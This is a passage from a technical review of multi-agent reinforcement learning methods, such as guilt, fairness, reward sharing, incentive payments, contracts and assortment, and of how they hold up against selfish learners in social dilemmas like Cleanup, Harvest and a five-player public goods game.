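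The games differ in what an agent has to do to cooperate. In Cleanup, it has to take an action, which is cleaning the river. A guilty agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, since that makes apples for the others to eat, so guilt gives it a direct incentive to clean. A fine gives no such incentive, because an agent fined in the orchard learns that the orchard is dangerous or that it should avoid the agent that fined it, and neither lesson teaches it to clean.

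In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving an apple alone. Guilt is a noisy signal for this, because whether a particular apple should stay depends on the constantly changing layout. But a fine is imposed when and where an agent over-harvests. Timing seems to matter a good deal, because the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest.

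They also argue on theoretical grounds that whether guilt or punishment works depends on how many agents cooperate when learning starts. In the short run, a defector earns more than a cooperator, and guilt reduces that advantage in proportion to the share of the group that cooperates. Cooperating becomes the better short-run choice only when the guilt weight times that share is greater than 1. Guilt therefore requires some initial cooperators, which early learning produces in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Harvest does start with many defectors, which punishment requires.

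Hughes and colleagues say that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and cite as evidence that cooperation required a homogeneous guilty population, though elsewhere they say only that guilty agents must be a large proportion. This evidence is consistent with guilty agents continuing to clean while selfish ones eat, but also with guilty agents ceasing to clean, in which case cooperation is fragile but nobody is exploited for long. The five-player game suggests that they stop cleaning. A guilty agent that is behind all its partners has no guilt penalty, so it trains only on its own reward, as a selfish agent does.

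A small test in the same paper gives better evidence of exploitability. Two agents were in separate rooms, and the one whose room held all the apples could press a button to send every uneaten apple to the other. Selfish learners never pressed it, while guilty agents did so significantly more often, although it could only reduce their own reward and the other agent had done nothing to earn the apples. Guilt responds to how much a partner has, not to what the partner did, so a free-rider that is poor for some other reason would still benefit from it.

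### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues put altruism and fairness into one formula. With two agents, the training reward is

(a × own return^ρ + (1 − a) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own return. When ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the poorer agent's return matters more. The returns are the rewards still to come in the episode, so an agent that has just cleaned isn't treated as poor if it is about to eat.

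The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which makes an agent very altruistic. Pairs were trained ten times with each method, and an agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. In the hard version, the beam failed half the time.

| Training reward | Both clean, hard version | Both clean, normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
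| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Pairs with a team reward always split into one cleaner and one harvester. In the hard version, these pairs cleaned almost as much in total as pairs with the combined preference but earned 42% less. When Wei and colleagues varied the two parameters, more altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while more fairness spread it more evenly without changing the amount much. With extreme altruism, equality collapsed again, because an agent that hardly values its own return will do all the cleaning.

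Fairness contributed less in Harvest. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 didn't fully prevent the decline in returns during training. This agrees with the weak effect of guilt that Hughes and colleagues found there.

The paper appeared online in July 2026 but has a 2022 conference header, so its evidence is probably older than the posting date suggests. None of its groups included a selfish learner, and Wei and colleagues list their agents' reluctance to punish free-riders as a limitation.

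The formula can be applied to the five-player game. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.3 on its own reward and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among its four partners, with ρ = 0.2. If three of the partners free-ride, its training reward is 1.24 when it contributes and 1.15 when it doesn't, so it goes on contributing and earns 0.8. It stops only when all four free-ride, and then by a narrow margin (0.992 for contributing against 1 for not contributing). In every other case, it acts as an altruist towards selfish learners. Its fairness term evens out the work among agents that share the preference but does little to protect them against agents that don't.

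Xu and colleagues' method, described earlier, combines the two motives with logarithms. During learning, it divides each agent's gain by that agent's expected return, so an apple counts for less if the agent that eats it already has many. A successful free-rider's gains therefore carry little weight.

In seven-agent Cleanup with full weight on the others, this objective led to about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. Maximising the plain sum gave about 40. For two-player dilemmas, Xu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is stable if the weight on the other player is at least

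(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

when T is greater than R. The same calculation for the five-player game gives a threshold that rises with the number of free-riders.

| Free-riding partners (of 4) | λ needed, sum of rewards | λ needed, sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.68 |

An agent with λ = 0.35 on the logarithms would contribute alongside up to two free-riders and stop at three, the point at which contributors start to earn less than they would in an all-selfish group. An agent with guilt but no envy does the same for any β from 1.2 up to 2.4.

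Training such an agent from scratch could be difficult. If its partners contribute half the time, contributing is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.38, so a group with λ = 0.35 might never start cooperating. A designer could start with a higher λ and lower it once the group cooperates, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they include selfish learners in their groups. Logarithms also require positive rewards, which rules out large fines, and adding a constant to every reward changes the threshold for λ.

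### Agents that earn different amounts

All the fairness preferences discussed so far treat a gap in reward as a sign that somebody isn't cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt predicted problems when players benefit unequally from cooperation, even if punishment is available. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found such problems in learning agents.

In one experiment, ten agents played Harvest. Five received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Inequity-averse agents in the low-reward half fell behind whatever they did, and the penalties were so heavy that they stopped moving while the other half ate the apples. With a Social Value Orientation target of equal rewards, the low-reward agents used their beams mainly against the high-reward ones, whether or not they had done anything wrong, because removing a high earner from the map for 25 steps narrowed the gap.

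Demir and colleagues made three changes to inequity-averse agents. They rescaled each agent's smoothed reward to run from 0 at its lowest value so far in the episode to 1 at its highest, and compared only the rescaled values. They let the designer give a stronger social penalty to agents whose actions have more effect. They also had agents exchange estimates with those they could see, so no agent needed access to all rewards. With these changes, low-reward agents stopped singling out high-reward ones, and agents of both kinds harvested more sustainably. In a two-player game where taking the other agent's coins harms it, the revised agents learned to take only their own coins.

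However, rescaling could be dangerous around selfish learners, and these experiments included none. Suppose the five-player game is repeated with one free-rider that earns 2.6 every round and four contributors that earn 1.6. Each agent's smoothed reward climbs steadily from zero, so it is always at its highest value so far and its rescaled value is always 1. The free-rider therefore appears as well off as the contributors, and the rescaled values trigger neither guilt nor envy. Rescaling corrects for some agents naturally earning more, but it also hides higher earnings that come from free-riding. Agents also pass these values to each other, and a selfish learner built by somebody else might not report its own honestly.

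### Choosing a preference

The five-player game lets a designer who expects a certain share of selfish agents make a direct comparison. The table gives a prosocial agent's mean own reward and the selfish share at which the population would settle if it started with a few selfish agents and types with higher rewards spread. It assumes that groups are drawn at random from a large population, and that prosocial agents can tell how many free-riders are in each group and respond at once.

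| Preference | 10% selfish | 30% | 50% | 70% | Selfish share settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, λ = 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Guilt, β = 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 69% |
| Guilt, β = 0.9 | 1.83 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 1.05 | 20% |
| Guilt and envy, both 0.9 | 1.66 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0% |

If the selfish share is fixed, for example because the designer controls who joins, tolerance helps. Agents with strong guilt and no envy do at least as well as altruists at every share in the table, and the least tolerant agents do worse than altruists until the selfish share passes about 60%. A designer who cares only about the group total should choose altruism.

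If selfish agents can spread, the order reverses. A selfish agent earns 1.0 in every group it joins with agents that tolerate no free-riders. It never earns more than they do, so it eventually disappears, and the remaining agents then earn 2.0 each. Selfish agents earn the most among altruists and eventually replace them. With β = 0.9 and no envy, the population settles at 20% selfish agents, and everyone earns about 1.66.

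Agents that can't recognise free-riders lose this protection. With α = β = 0.9, they contribute everywhere as long as fewer than one agent in six is selfish. Below that threshold selfish agents earn more, as they do among altruists, so their share grows. Once it passes one in six, all contributions stop. An agent that sees only a small part of the map, or that changes its behaviour only through slow retraining, is probably closer to this case than to the cases in the table.

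The kind of game matters as much as the proportion of selfish agents. In a game like Cleanup, where somebody has to do unrewarded work, envy didn't help, and guilt or a mix of altruism and fairness is the better choice, but only if nearly all the agents have it. When most agents are selfish learners and one or two cleaners are enough, an altruist can still keep the river clean, though it earns little or nothing itself.

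In a game like Harvest, where agents have to limit how much they take, a few envious agents can restrain a selfish majority if they can punish at little loss to themselves. The designer should test envy weights smaller than 5 and judge the result by collective return after fines. If punishment isn't available, the evidence for fairness in such games is weak, and Wei and colleagues had more success with altruism. Where agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour, comparing raw rewards is a mistake, with or without selfish learners. Rescaling the rewards is safe only among agents the designer already trusts to cooperate.

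## Letting agents learn how much reward to share

A designer who can't predict which partners an agent will meet might let the agent learn its own altruism weight. The obvious method is to have the agent try different values of λ and keep the one that maximises its own reward. This fails in the five-player game. An agent with λ above 0.375 contributes, which lowers its own reward by 0.6 whatever the others do, so the search pushes λ below 0.375. If all five agents search this way, each ends up with a reward of 1.0 instead of 2.0. The final weights are also hard to interpret, because every λ from 0 to just under 0.375 produces the same behaviour. An agent that stops at 0.3 therefore acts exactly like a selfish learner, even though its weight is above zero.

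### When altruism pays its owner

Altruism can raise an agent's own reward if partners respond to it. Economists study this with models in which preferences evolve. Agents act on their preferences, and preferences spread when the agents who hold them earn the most reward for themselves. In *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable?*, Bester and Güth (1998) assumed that two agents meet, see each other's altruism weights and play the resulting equilibrium.

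Suppose each agent chooses a level of effort. If one chooses x and its partner chooses y, the first agent's own reward is x × (10 + 0.5y − x). More effort by one agent raises its partner's reward and also increases how much the partner gains from extra effort. The table compares selfish agents with agents that have λ = 1/3.

| First agent / partner | Efforts | Own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish / selfish | 6.67 / 6.67 | 44.4 / 44.4 |
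| Altruist / selfish, weight visible | 7.27 / 6.82 | 44.6 / 46.5 |
| Altruist / selfish, weight hidden | 7.22 / 6.67 | 44.1 / 46.3 |
| Altruist / altruist | 7.50 / 7.50 | 46.9 / 46.9 |

When the selfish partner can see the weight, it expects more effort from the altruist and works harder itself. The altruist gains slightly more from that response than it loses through its own extra effort. When the weight is hidden, the partner doesn't respond and the altruist loses. Even when the weight is visible, the selfish partner gains far more than the altruist does, so the altruist can benefit from its altruism and still end up behind its partner.

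An altruist facing another altruist earns 46.9. It would earn 46.5 if it turned selfish and 45.0 if it raised λ to 1. The stable weight in this game is k/(2 − k), where k is the 0.5 in the reward formula. If k is negative, effort harms the partner. An altruist then holds back and the partner responds by doing more, so selfishness earns more than altruism. This resembles open Harvest, where team-reward agents that held back left more apples for a selfish one. In the five-player game, one agent's contribution doesn't change what another gains by contributing, so altruism doesn't lead the others to contribute more.

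In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed any preference over combinations of actions, not only altruistic ones. They assumed that agents from a large population meet in random pairs and play an equilibrium given what each agent knows. If agents see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they do not, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in own rewards, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. These conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent, although even a slight chance of observation can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium.

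Seeing preferences helps only if agents act on what they see. Altruists with a fixed λ of 0.5 contribute to the five-player game even when they know that a partner is selfish, so that partner still gains 0.6 by dropping its altruism. If each agent instead contributes only when it sees that all its partners have the same conditional preference, then an agent that drops the preference causes its partners to stop contributing, and its payoff falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The preference also has to be hard to fake, because an agent that displayed it but kept its unit would earn 2.6.

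Trained agents can't normally inspect each other's training rewards, so the algorithms below either train the sharing rule on a different objective or tie reward transfers to behaviour.

### Sharing to raise the group's reward

Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, gave each agent two policies. Their method, LToS, works as follows:

1. The upper policy looks at the agent's surroundings and decides what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to give each neighbour.
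2. The lower policy sees the fractions that neighbours are offering and chooses an action.
3. The environment pays out rewards, and the agents share them as announced.
4. The lower policy learns to raise the agent's reward after sharing. The upper policy learns to raise the total reward of the whole group.

Sharing redistributes the agents' rewards without changing the group total, which lets each agent train its upper policy without a central controller.

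In a small corridor game, two agents did best by walking to separate goals, but each was tempted by a nearer goal that only one could win. Selfish learners both went for the nearer goal and averaged about 0.5. LToS agents learned to have one agent give the other all its reward at first. This removed the temptation for both, and they came close to the maximum of 1.

The larger tests had 20 agents that could eat food or attack each other, and traffic lights at 36 intersections or on a road network from Shenzhen. The traffic columns give the average number of red lights per vehicle at each intersection, so lower is better.

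| Sharing | Food game, reward per step | Traffic grid | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed fractions | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Learned fractions | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Most traffic agents kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, when their decisions affected their neighbours most. Fixed fractions can't adjust this way, which probably explains why they helped so little.

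Every agent in these LToS groups used LToS, but the five-player game suggests how a selfish partner would affect them. Suppose four agents share to maximise the group total and the fifth keeps everything it gets. If each of the four gives the fifth 37.5% of what it earns, contributing loses the fifth agent 0.6 and returns 4 × 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.6 through those shares, so a slightly larger share makes contributing worthwhile. The four also have reason to contribute if each keeps 15% of what it earns and, after giving the fifth agent its share, splits the rest among the other three. Each then loses 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 by contributing and gets back about 0.19.

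The group total rises from 9 to 10. But the selfish agent ends up with 5.0 and the other four with 1.25 each, less than the 1.6 they would have had by contributing and giving it nothing. Training an upper policy on the group total would favor this arrangement, because the total doesn't depend on who gets the reward.

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) also lets agents mix their rewards, but starts each one entirely selfish and penalises it for moving away from that. The aim is to lower the price of anarchy. Calculating it would require the game's best outcome and its worst equilibrium, so each agent uses an upper bound that it estimates from its recent learning. In the version for reinforcement learners, an agent makes a small random change to its mix and tries it for a while. If its mixed reward falls over the trial, it moves the mix in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves the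 mix alone.

Gemp and colleagues report better outcomes for both individual agents and the group in several games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network. They guarantee only that mixing the agents' rewards preserves the total. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite rules out any general mechanism that is fully efficient, needs no outside money, gives every agent a reason to join and gives none a reason to deviate. A selfish learner may therefore do better by not joining.

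Small changes in how much an agent shares may also show no benefit. In the five-player game, nobody contributes until agents share at least 60% of their rewards. An agent that goes from sharing nothing to sharing 5% sees no change in anyone's behaviour, so a search by small steps gives little information about whether sharing more would help.

### Paying others to raise one's own reward

An agent doesn't need to care about the group to share. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent that pays others because their changed behaviour benefits it. They call the method LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy, which learns from environmental rewards and any payments received, and a separate incentive function, which sets a payment for each action by another agent. Training repeats four steps:

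1. The agents play an episode and pay each other according to their current incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its total reward, including payments.
3. They play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

In the last step, the agent works out how giving the recipient slightly more reward would have changed the recipient's policy update, and how that change would have affected the agent's own reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle here because it credits an action with rewards from the same episode, while shared reward usually takes many episodes to change what the recipient does.

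Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming each can calculate exactly how the rewards it gives affect the other's learning. An agent that cannot do this needs a model of how its partners learn, including estimates of their observations and rewards, which is hard to build when someone else designed the partners.

A selfish learner is a suitable recipient of shared reward, since it responds to any transfer that makes cooperating worthwhile, but another agent must be willing to give it. In a two-player version of Escape Room, a transfer just above 1 covers the other agent's loss from pulling the lever and leaves the giver almost 9 of the 10 at the door. In the five-player game, a selfish agent needs more than 0.6 to contribute, but its contribution brings each partner only 0.4, so no partner would give that much alone.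 Two partners giving 0.3 each would gain 0.1 each, and four giving 0.15 each would gain 0.25 each. But each partner would rather leave the giving to the others, so rewarding contributions is itself a social dilemma.

It also matters whether the reward an agent gives to others is subtracted from its own. Kong and colleagues point out that LIO doesn't subtract it, so the total reward in the game can grow. In their larger version of Cleanup, with eight agents, LIO groups earned a total reward of 1.3, while groups using their own method, LASE, earned 56.5.

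### Paying partners for how much they help

LASE does take its payments out of the agent's own reward. On every step, it estimates how much each partner's action helped it, compared with what it expected that partner to do:

share paid to partner = (value of what happened − average value over the partner's predicted actions) / ((N − 1) × (value if the partner had acted best − value if it had acted worst))

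"Value" is the agent's estimate of its own future reward, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If the calculated share is negative, the agent gives nothing. It can give each partner at most 1/(N − 1) of its reward. The agent predicts a partner's actions by approximating what that partner can see and feeding the approximation into a network.

In the five-player game, suppose an agent expects a partner to contribute with probability q, and the partner does contribute. The help was worth 0.4, of which the agent expected 0.4q, so it gives the partner (1 − q)/4 of its reward. This share falls from a quarter when the contribution is completely unexpected to zero when it is fully expected. The incentive to contribute therefore weakens as cooperation becomes reliable, which may be why two LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled at cooperating about 93% of the time.

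Kong and colleagues tested one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted partners: one that always tried to clean, one that always tried to collect apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave clearly the largest share of reward to the cleaner, less to the random agent and the least to the apple collector. So it distinguished helpful partners from unhelpful ones, but its formula would give nothing to a perfectly predictable cleaner. The cleaner presumably received a share because the LASE agent couldn't predict its individual moves.

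Kong and colleagues found that agents gave away less reward on average when they used the predictions than when they assumed every action was equally likely. The reduction was 24% in Cleanup and 35% in a coin-collecting game.

The main evidence that these payments can change a selfish partner's behaviour is the trial with three selfish learners, one of which started cleaning. On the smaller scale of the five-player game, a selfish learner that accepts payments but makes none would contribute about 67% of the time, and the four LASE agents playing with it about 66%. This assumes that all predictions are accurate and that each agent adjusts its behaviour until contributing and keeping bring it the same reward.

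After reward sharing, the selfish learner averages 2.05 and each LASE agent 1.56. Unconditional altruists would get slightly more, 1.6, but their selfish partner would get 2.6. So LASE does little for the agents that use it in this game, but it halves the reward gap between the two types, which should slow the spread of selfish agents without stopping it.

### Caring less when others earn more

An agent can adjust how much weight it gives its partners' rewards instead of transferring reward to them. *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that needs only the agent's own reward and the group's average. The agent trains on (1 − w) × own reward + w × group average, raising w when it earns more than the average and lowering w when it earns less. SA-IGA is the theoretical version, in which agents know the game and each other's policies, while SA-PGA is the practical version,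 which estimates the value of each action from experience.

Zhang and colleagues show that for two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is stable if both have w above 0.8, and mutual defection if both have w below 0.4. A w of 0.8 is the same as an altruism weight of 2/3. Most of their simulations started with w at 0.85, just inside the cooperative range.

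When an SA-PGA agent played a selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it lost its concern for its partner and ended up defecting. The same happened in a three-player public goods game with either one or two selfish opponents, where SA-PGA agents were inclined to contribute at first but stopped once they had fallen behind. In a third game, whose only equilibrium involves random choices, the agent stayed prosocial with a selfish partner and reached the best total outcome, so a selfish partner alone isn't enough to make it selfish.

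This protection can work slowly in the five-player game. An agent with this training reward contributes if w is above 0.75. Suppose four agents start at w = 0.85 and the fifth player free-rides. Each contributor earns 1.6 and the group average is 1.8, so at the learning rate of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues used, w falls by 0.0002 per round. After about 500 rounds, all four agents stop contributing and everyone earns 1.0.

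That leaves the four agents worse off than the exploitation did. Under the rule, an agent stops cooperating because it is behind, whether or not stopping would leave it better off. Cooperation would not restart if the free-rider left, because agents with equal rewards have no reason to raise w again. A full-time cleaner in Cleanup could set off the same decline without any selfish learner, since it earns less than the group average even when everyone else is prosocial.

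### Exploitation through the payments themselves

Payments meant to reward cooperation can leave either the payer or the recipient worse off. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh (Chelărescu, 2021), measured this by comparing LIO agents with independent selfish learners. The thesis counts an agent as exploited if, after payments, it earns less than it would have under independent learning.

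The first test used a two-player Escape Room in which the door gave a reward of 1.1 instead of 10. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever while the other collected the reward at the door. The first agent later stopped receiving rewards from the second but kept pulling the lever at a loss, presumably because it had stopped trying other actions and so didn't discover that staying put was better.

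In this game, an agent loses 1 unit of reward at the lever and gains 1.1 at the door, so in a fair deal the reward transferred has to be between 1 and 1.1. This range is so narrow that even a small error leaves one agent worse off than if it had never cooperated.

Chelărescu then gave agents an action that rejected incoming payments. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying at the start. An agent that rejects a payment no longer learns from it, so its partner cannot make the lever worthwhile.

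In Cleanup, the agent that gave rewards lost out. With LIO, one agent cleaned and ended with about +100, while the other collected apples, rewarded the cleaner and ended with about −60. Independent learners got about 5 each, so LIO raised the group total from about 10 to about 40 but left the rewarding agent about 65 worse off. When that agent tried to give less, the cleaner stopped working. Being able to reject rewards can't help an agent that gives too much.

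These results come from one implementation with default settings, so the size of the losses may not carry over to other methods. They show that a designer has to measure both sides' rewards after payments, since the worker lost in Escape Room but gained at the payer's expense in Cleanup.

### Payments when rewards change

A payment that works can fail if the rewards in the environment change. In the five-player game, a payment of 0.7 for contributing is enough to get a selfish learner to contribute. If every reward doubles, the learner gains 1.2 by keeping its unit, so the same payment is no longer enough, although the dilemma is otherwise identical.

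*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method in which agents adjust each other's training rewards based on differences in reward. When an agent's latest result is at least as good as it expected, it sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its training reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own.

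Suppose one agent in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma defects and gets 5 while its partner cooperates and gets 0. The defector sends 5 and the partner replies with −5. The defector then trains on 0 and the partner on 5, so their payoffs are swapped, and cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. If all rewards double, the reply doubles too.

Altmann and colleagues trained groups of two to 12 agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin game and Harvest, with 20 runs per method. During training they made rewards grow steadily, shrink towards zero, jump in steps or oscillate. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three changes, and recovered from brief dips when rewards oscillated. LIO maintained its performance in the four-player coin game but got clearly worse in the other games. A method with fixed payments of 1 matched DRIVE when rewards stayed the same, but usually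 deteriorated when rewards changed.

The exchange depends on every agent following the protocol. With two agents, one gains what the other loses. In the five-player game, a lone free-rider would send its reward of 2.6, and each contributor would reply with −1. If only the free-rider sends its reward, it trains on 1.6 and each contributor trains on 2.6. These rewards total 12, although the group earned only 9. A designer who controls the whole group can use such adjustments to shape training, but the agents couldn't actually pay each other these amounts.

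An outsider can also refuse to take part. Altmann and colleagues analyse this possibility but do not test it. A defector that never sends its reward receives no replies and keeps its full payoff. False replies from a neighbour can also penalise an honest agent. They conclude that no method that relies on agents' self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. A selfish learner that someone else trained only on environmental rewards would be such an agent.

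### Agreeing on transfers in advance

Most of these methods let an agent change or stop its payments whenever that suits it. A binding agreement removes that option and can make joining worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its own reward.

In the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues use to define the self-interest level, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Suppose agents decide before the five-player game whether to commit to s = 0.38, just below the limit of 0.4. If all five commit, they all contribute and get 2.0 each. If one refuses and keeps everything, the limit drops to 1/3, so the other four no longer have a reason to contribute. Everyone then earns 1.0 before transfers. The refuser ends up with 1.62 after the others' payments, less than the 2.0 it would have had by joining.

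A more generous commitment works less well. If one agent refuses at s = 0.3, the other four still contribute, so the refuser gets 3.72 and each of the others gets 1.32. Sharing only slightly more than necessary protects the group better, because cooperation then depends on everyone's participation. It is also risky, because an agent that commits alone gets only 0.38.

A contract can tie payments to actions instead of sharing a fixed fraction of reward. Kong and colleagues mention such contracts as a way to give only to agents that behave as agreed. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that can propose binding transfers before playing and accept or reject others' proposals. It proves that if agents can observe the whole game and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which agents also plan rationally for later steps gives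 the group the highest possible total reward.

In the five-player game, a simple contract would make any agent that keeps its unit give up 0.7 of its reward, split among the other four. An agent that keeps its unit while everyone else contributes then gets 2.6 − 0.7 = 1.9, less than the 2.0 it would get by contributing. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, a selfish learner signs because it gets 2.0 with the contract and 1.0 without it.

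The table compares this contract with the earlier methods in a group of four prosocial agents and one selfish learner. Rewards include payments.

| Arrangement | Each prosocial agent | Selfish learner | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed altruism, no payments | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Sharing to maximise the group total | 1.25 | 5.0 | 10 |
| LASE payments | 1.56 | 2.05 | 8.3 |
| SA-PGA, once w has fallen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
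| Contract that all five must sign | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 |

The contract does best because it makes everyone else's cooperation depend on the selfish learner's decision. Visible preferences had the same effect in the economists' models. A contract doesn't require anyone to know what another agent values, but somebody has to check who contributed and enforce the payments. That is easy in the five-player game. In Cleanup, a contract could pay for each piece of waste removed, but in Harvest it would have to define which apples an agent should have left alone.

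The rule that everyone must sign is just as important. If the contract bound only those who signed, a selfish learner could refuse and earn 2.6 if the other four signed. A contract that took effect with three signatures would be easier to reach, but the group might stop at three. Each signer would then earn 1.2, and the two outsiders would earn 2.2 each. No signer would have a reason to withdraw, because that would cancel the contract and reduce its earnings to 1.0.

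Requiring everyone's signature also gives every agent a veto. If one agent refuses because of a fault or a poorly trained policy, the other four lose half their reward. A large open population will probably always include an agent that refuses, so prosocial agents there need a way to cooperate without those that won't sign.

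## Protecting prosocial agents by matching and group-level selection

Prosocial agents that can't get everyone to sign a contract can still do well if they mostly meet each other. Selfish learners then end up in groups where few others contribute, so prosocial agents don't have to punish anyone or change how they act.

### How much assortment is enough

Assortment, r, is the chance that a prosocial agent's partner is prosocial minus the chance that a selfish agent's partner is prosocial. It is 0 when a large population forms groups at random and 1 when the two types never meet.

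In the five-player game, each prosocial partner brings an agent 0.4. A prosocial agent has on average 4r more prosocial partners than a selfish agent does, which is worth 1.6r, but it gives up 0.6 by contributing. Prosocial agents therefore earn at least as much as selfish ones if

r ≥ (1 − m) / ((N − 1)m) = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375

Suppose half the population is selfish. With random groups, prosocial agents earn 1.2 on average and selfish agents earn 1.8. If r is 0.5, a prosocial agent has three prosocial partners on average and earns 1.6, while a selfish agent has one on average and earns 1.4. The selfish share doesn't appear in the condition, so prosocial agents earn more as long as r stays above 0.375, whether they are common or rare.

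### Why the threshold equals the altruism weight

An agent in this game also needs an altruism weight of 0.375 before it will contribute. The two numbers match because of a rule the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. An act that lowers an individual's own success by C and raises that of others by B can spread if rB is greater than C. Boyd and Schonmann (2019) explain that if individuals meet at random, altruists and non-altruists benefit equally from altruism, so only the loss affects how well altruists do relative to the rest. With assortment, altruists receive more of the benefits.

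In the five-player game, C is the contributor's net loss of 0.6 and B is the partners' total gain of 1.6. An altruist contributes if λB exceeds C, which is Hamilton's condition with λ in place of r. In Hamilton's rule, r determines how much of the partners' gain effectively comes back to agents of the altruist's own type. An agent with λ equal to r therefore contributes exactly when contributing gives its type a net benefit.

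A designer chooses λ, while r depends on where the agents are deployed, so the two are not automatically equal. Agents with λ = 0.5 in a population with r = 0.2 will contribute and lose ground to selfish ones.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive if agents met in pairs and couldn't see each other's preferences. The type they found, which they call homo moralis, maximises

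(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × (own payoff if the partner did the same)

An agent's degree of morality, κ, has to equal r. A population of such agents is stable, in that a few newcomers with any other preference earn less if they behave differently. The proof covers pairs, but the five-player game is simple enough for the proof to extend to it. An agent that contributes would gain an extra 1.6 if all four partners did the same, so it contributes if 1.6κ is at least 0.6, which is again the 0.375 condition.

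In other games the change can be gradual. Alger and Weibull give a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, where homo moralis always defects up to κ = 1/4, cooperates with increasing probability up to κ = 2/3, and always cooperates above that. The five-player game has no such middle range because keeping the unit always gains a player 0.6.

Morality of this kind and altruism can also lead to different behaviour. One of Alger and Weibull's examples resembles a two-agent version of Cleanup. If one agent harvests and the other cleans, the harvester gets 2 and the cleaner gets 1. If both do the same thing, they get nothing. Suppose a newcomer joins agents that always harvest. A fully moral newcomer (κ = 1) follows the policy that would be best if both agents used it, which is to choose between harvesting and cleaning at random. It earns 0.5 on average and its partner earns 1. An altruist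 with λ = 1 always cleans, so it earns 1 and its partner earns 2. Altruism looks like the better design for tasks that need a division of labour.

Later work has narrowed the theorem. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main result, offers a way to repair it, and shows that if agents can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Alger and Weibull had already found in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules* (2012) that selection on rules of behaviour can produce more or less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts for single acts. The link between matching and cooperation still holds. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) concludes that in symmetric social dilemmas, enough assortment selects the behaviour that players would choose if each did what was best for the others.

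### Selection between groups

Hamilton's rule compares the average rewards of the two types. The same result can be split into effects within groups and effects between them. Suppose each agent leaves copies in proportion to its own reward, so groups with higher average rewards grow faster. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* makes the same assumption about group growth when analyzing public goods games.

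In a population of two groups of five, one group has four prosocial agents and the other has one, so half the population is prosocial. The four prosocial agents in the first group earn 1.6 each and the one in the second earns 0.4, a total of 6.8. The selfish agent in the first group earns 2.6 and the four in the second earn 1.4 each, a total of 8.2. If agents reproduce in proportion to their earnings, the prosocial share falls to 6.8/15, or 45%, in the next generation.

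Adding a group of five prosocial agents and a group of five selfish ones leaves half the population prosocial, but the prosocial agents earn 16.8 in total and the selfish ones 13.2. The prosocial share of the population rises to 56%, even though it falls inside both mixed groups, from 80% to 71% in one and from 20% to 7% in the other.

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates these effects. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives for groups, with q as the prosocial share of a group, it is

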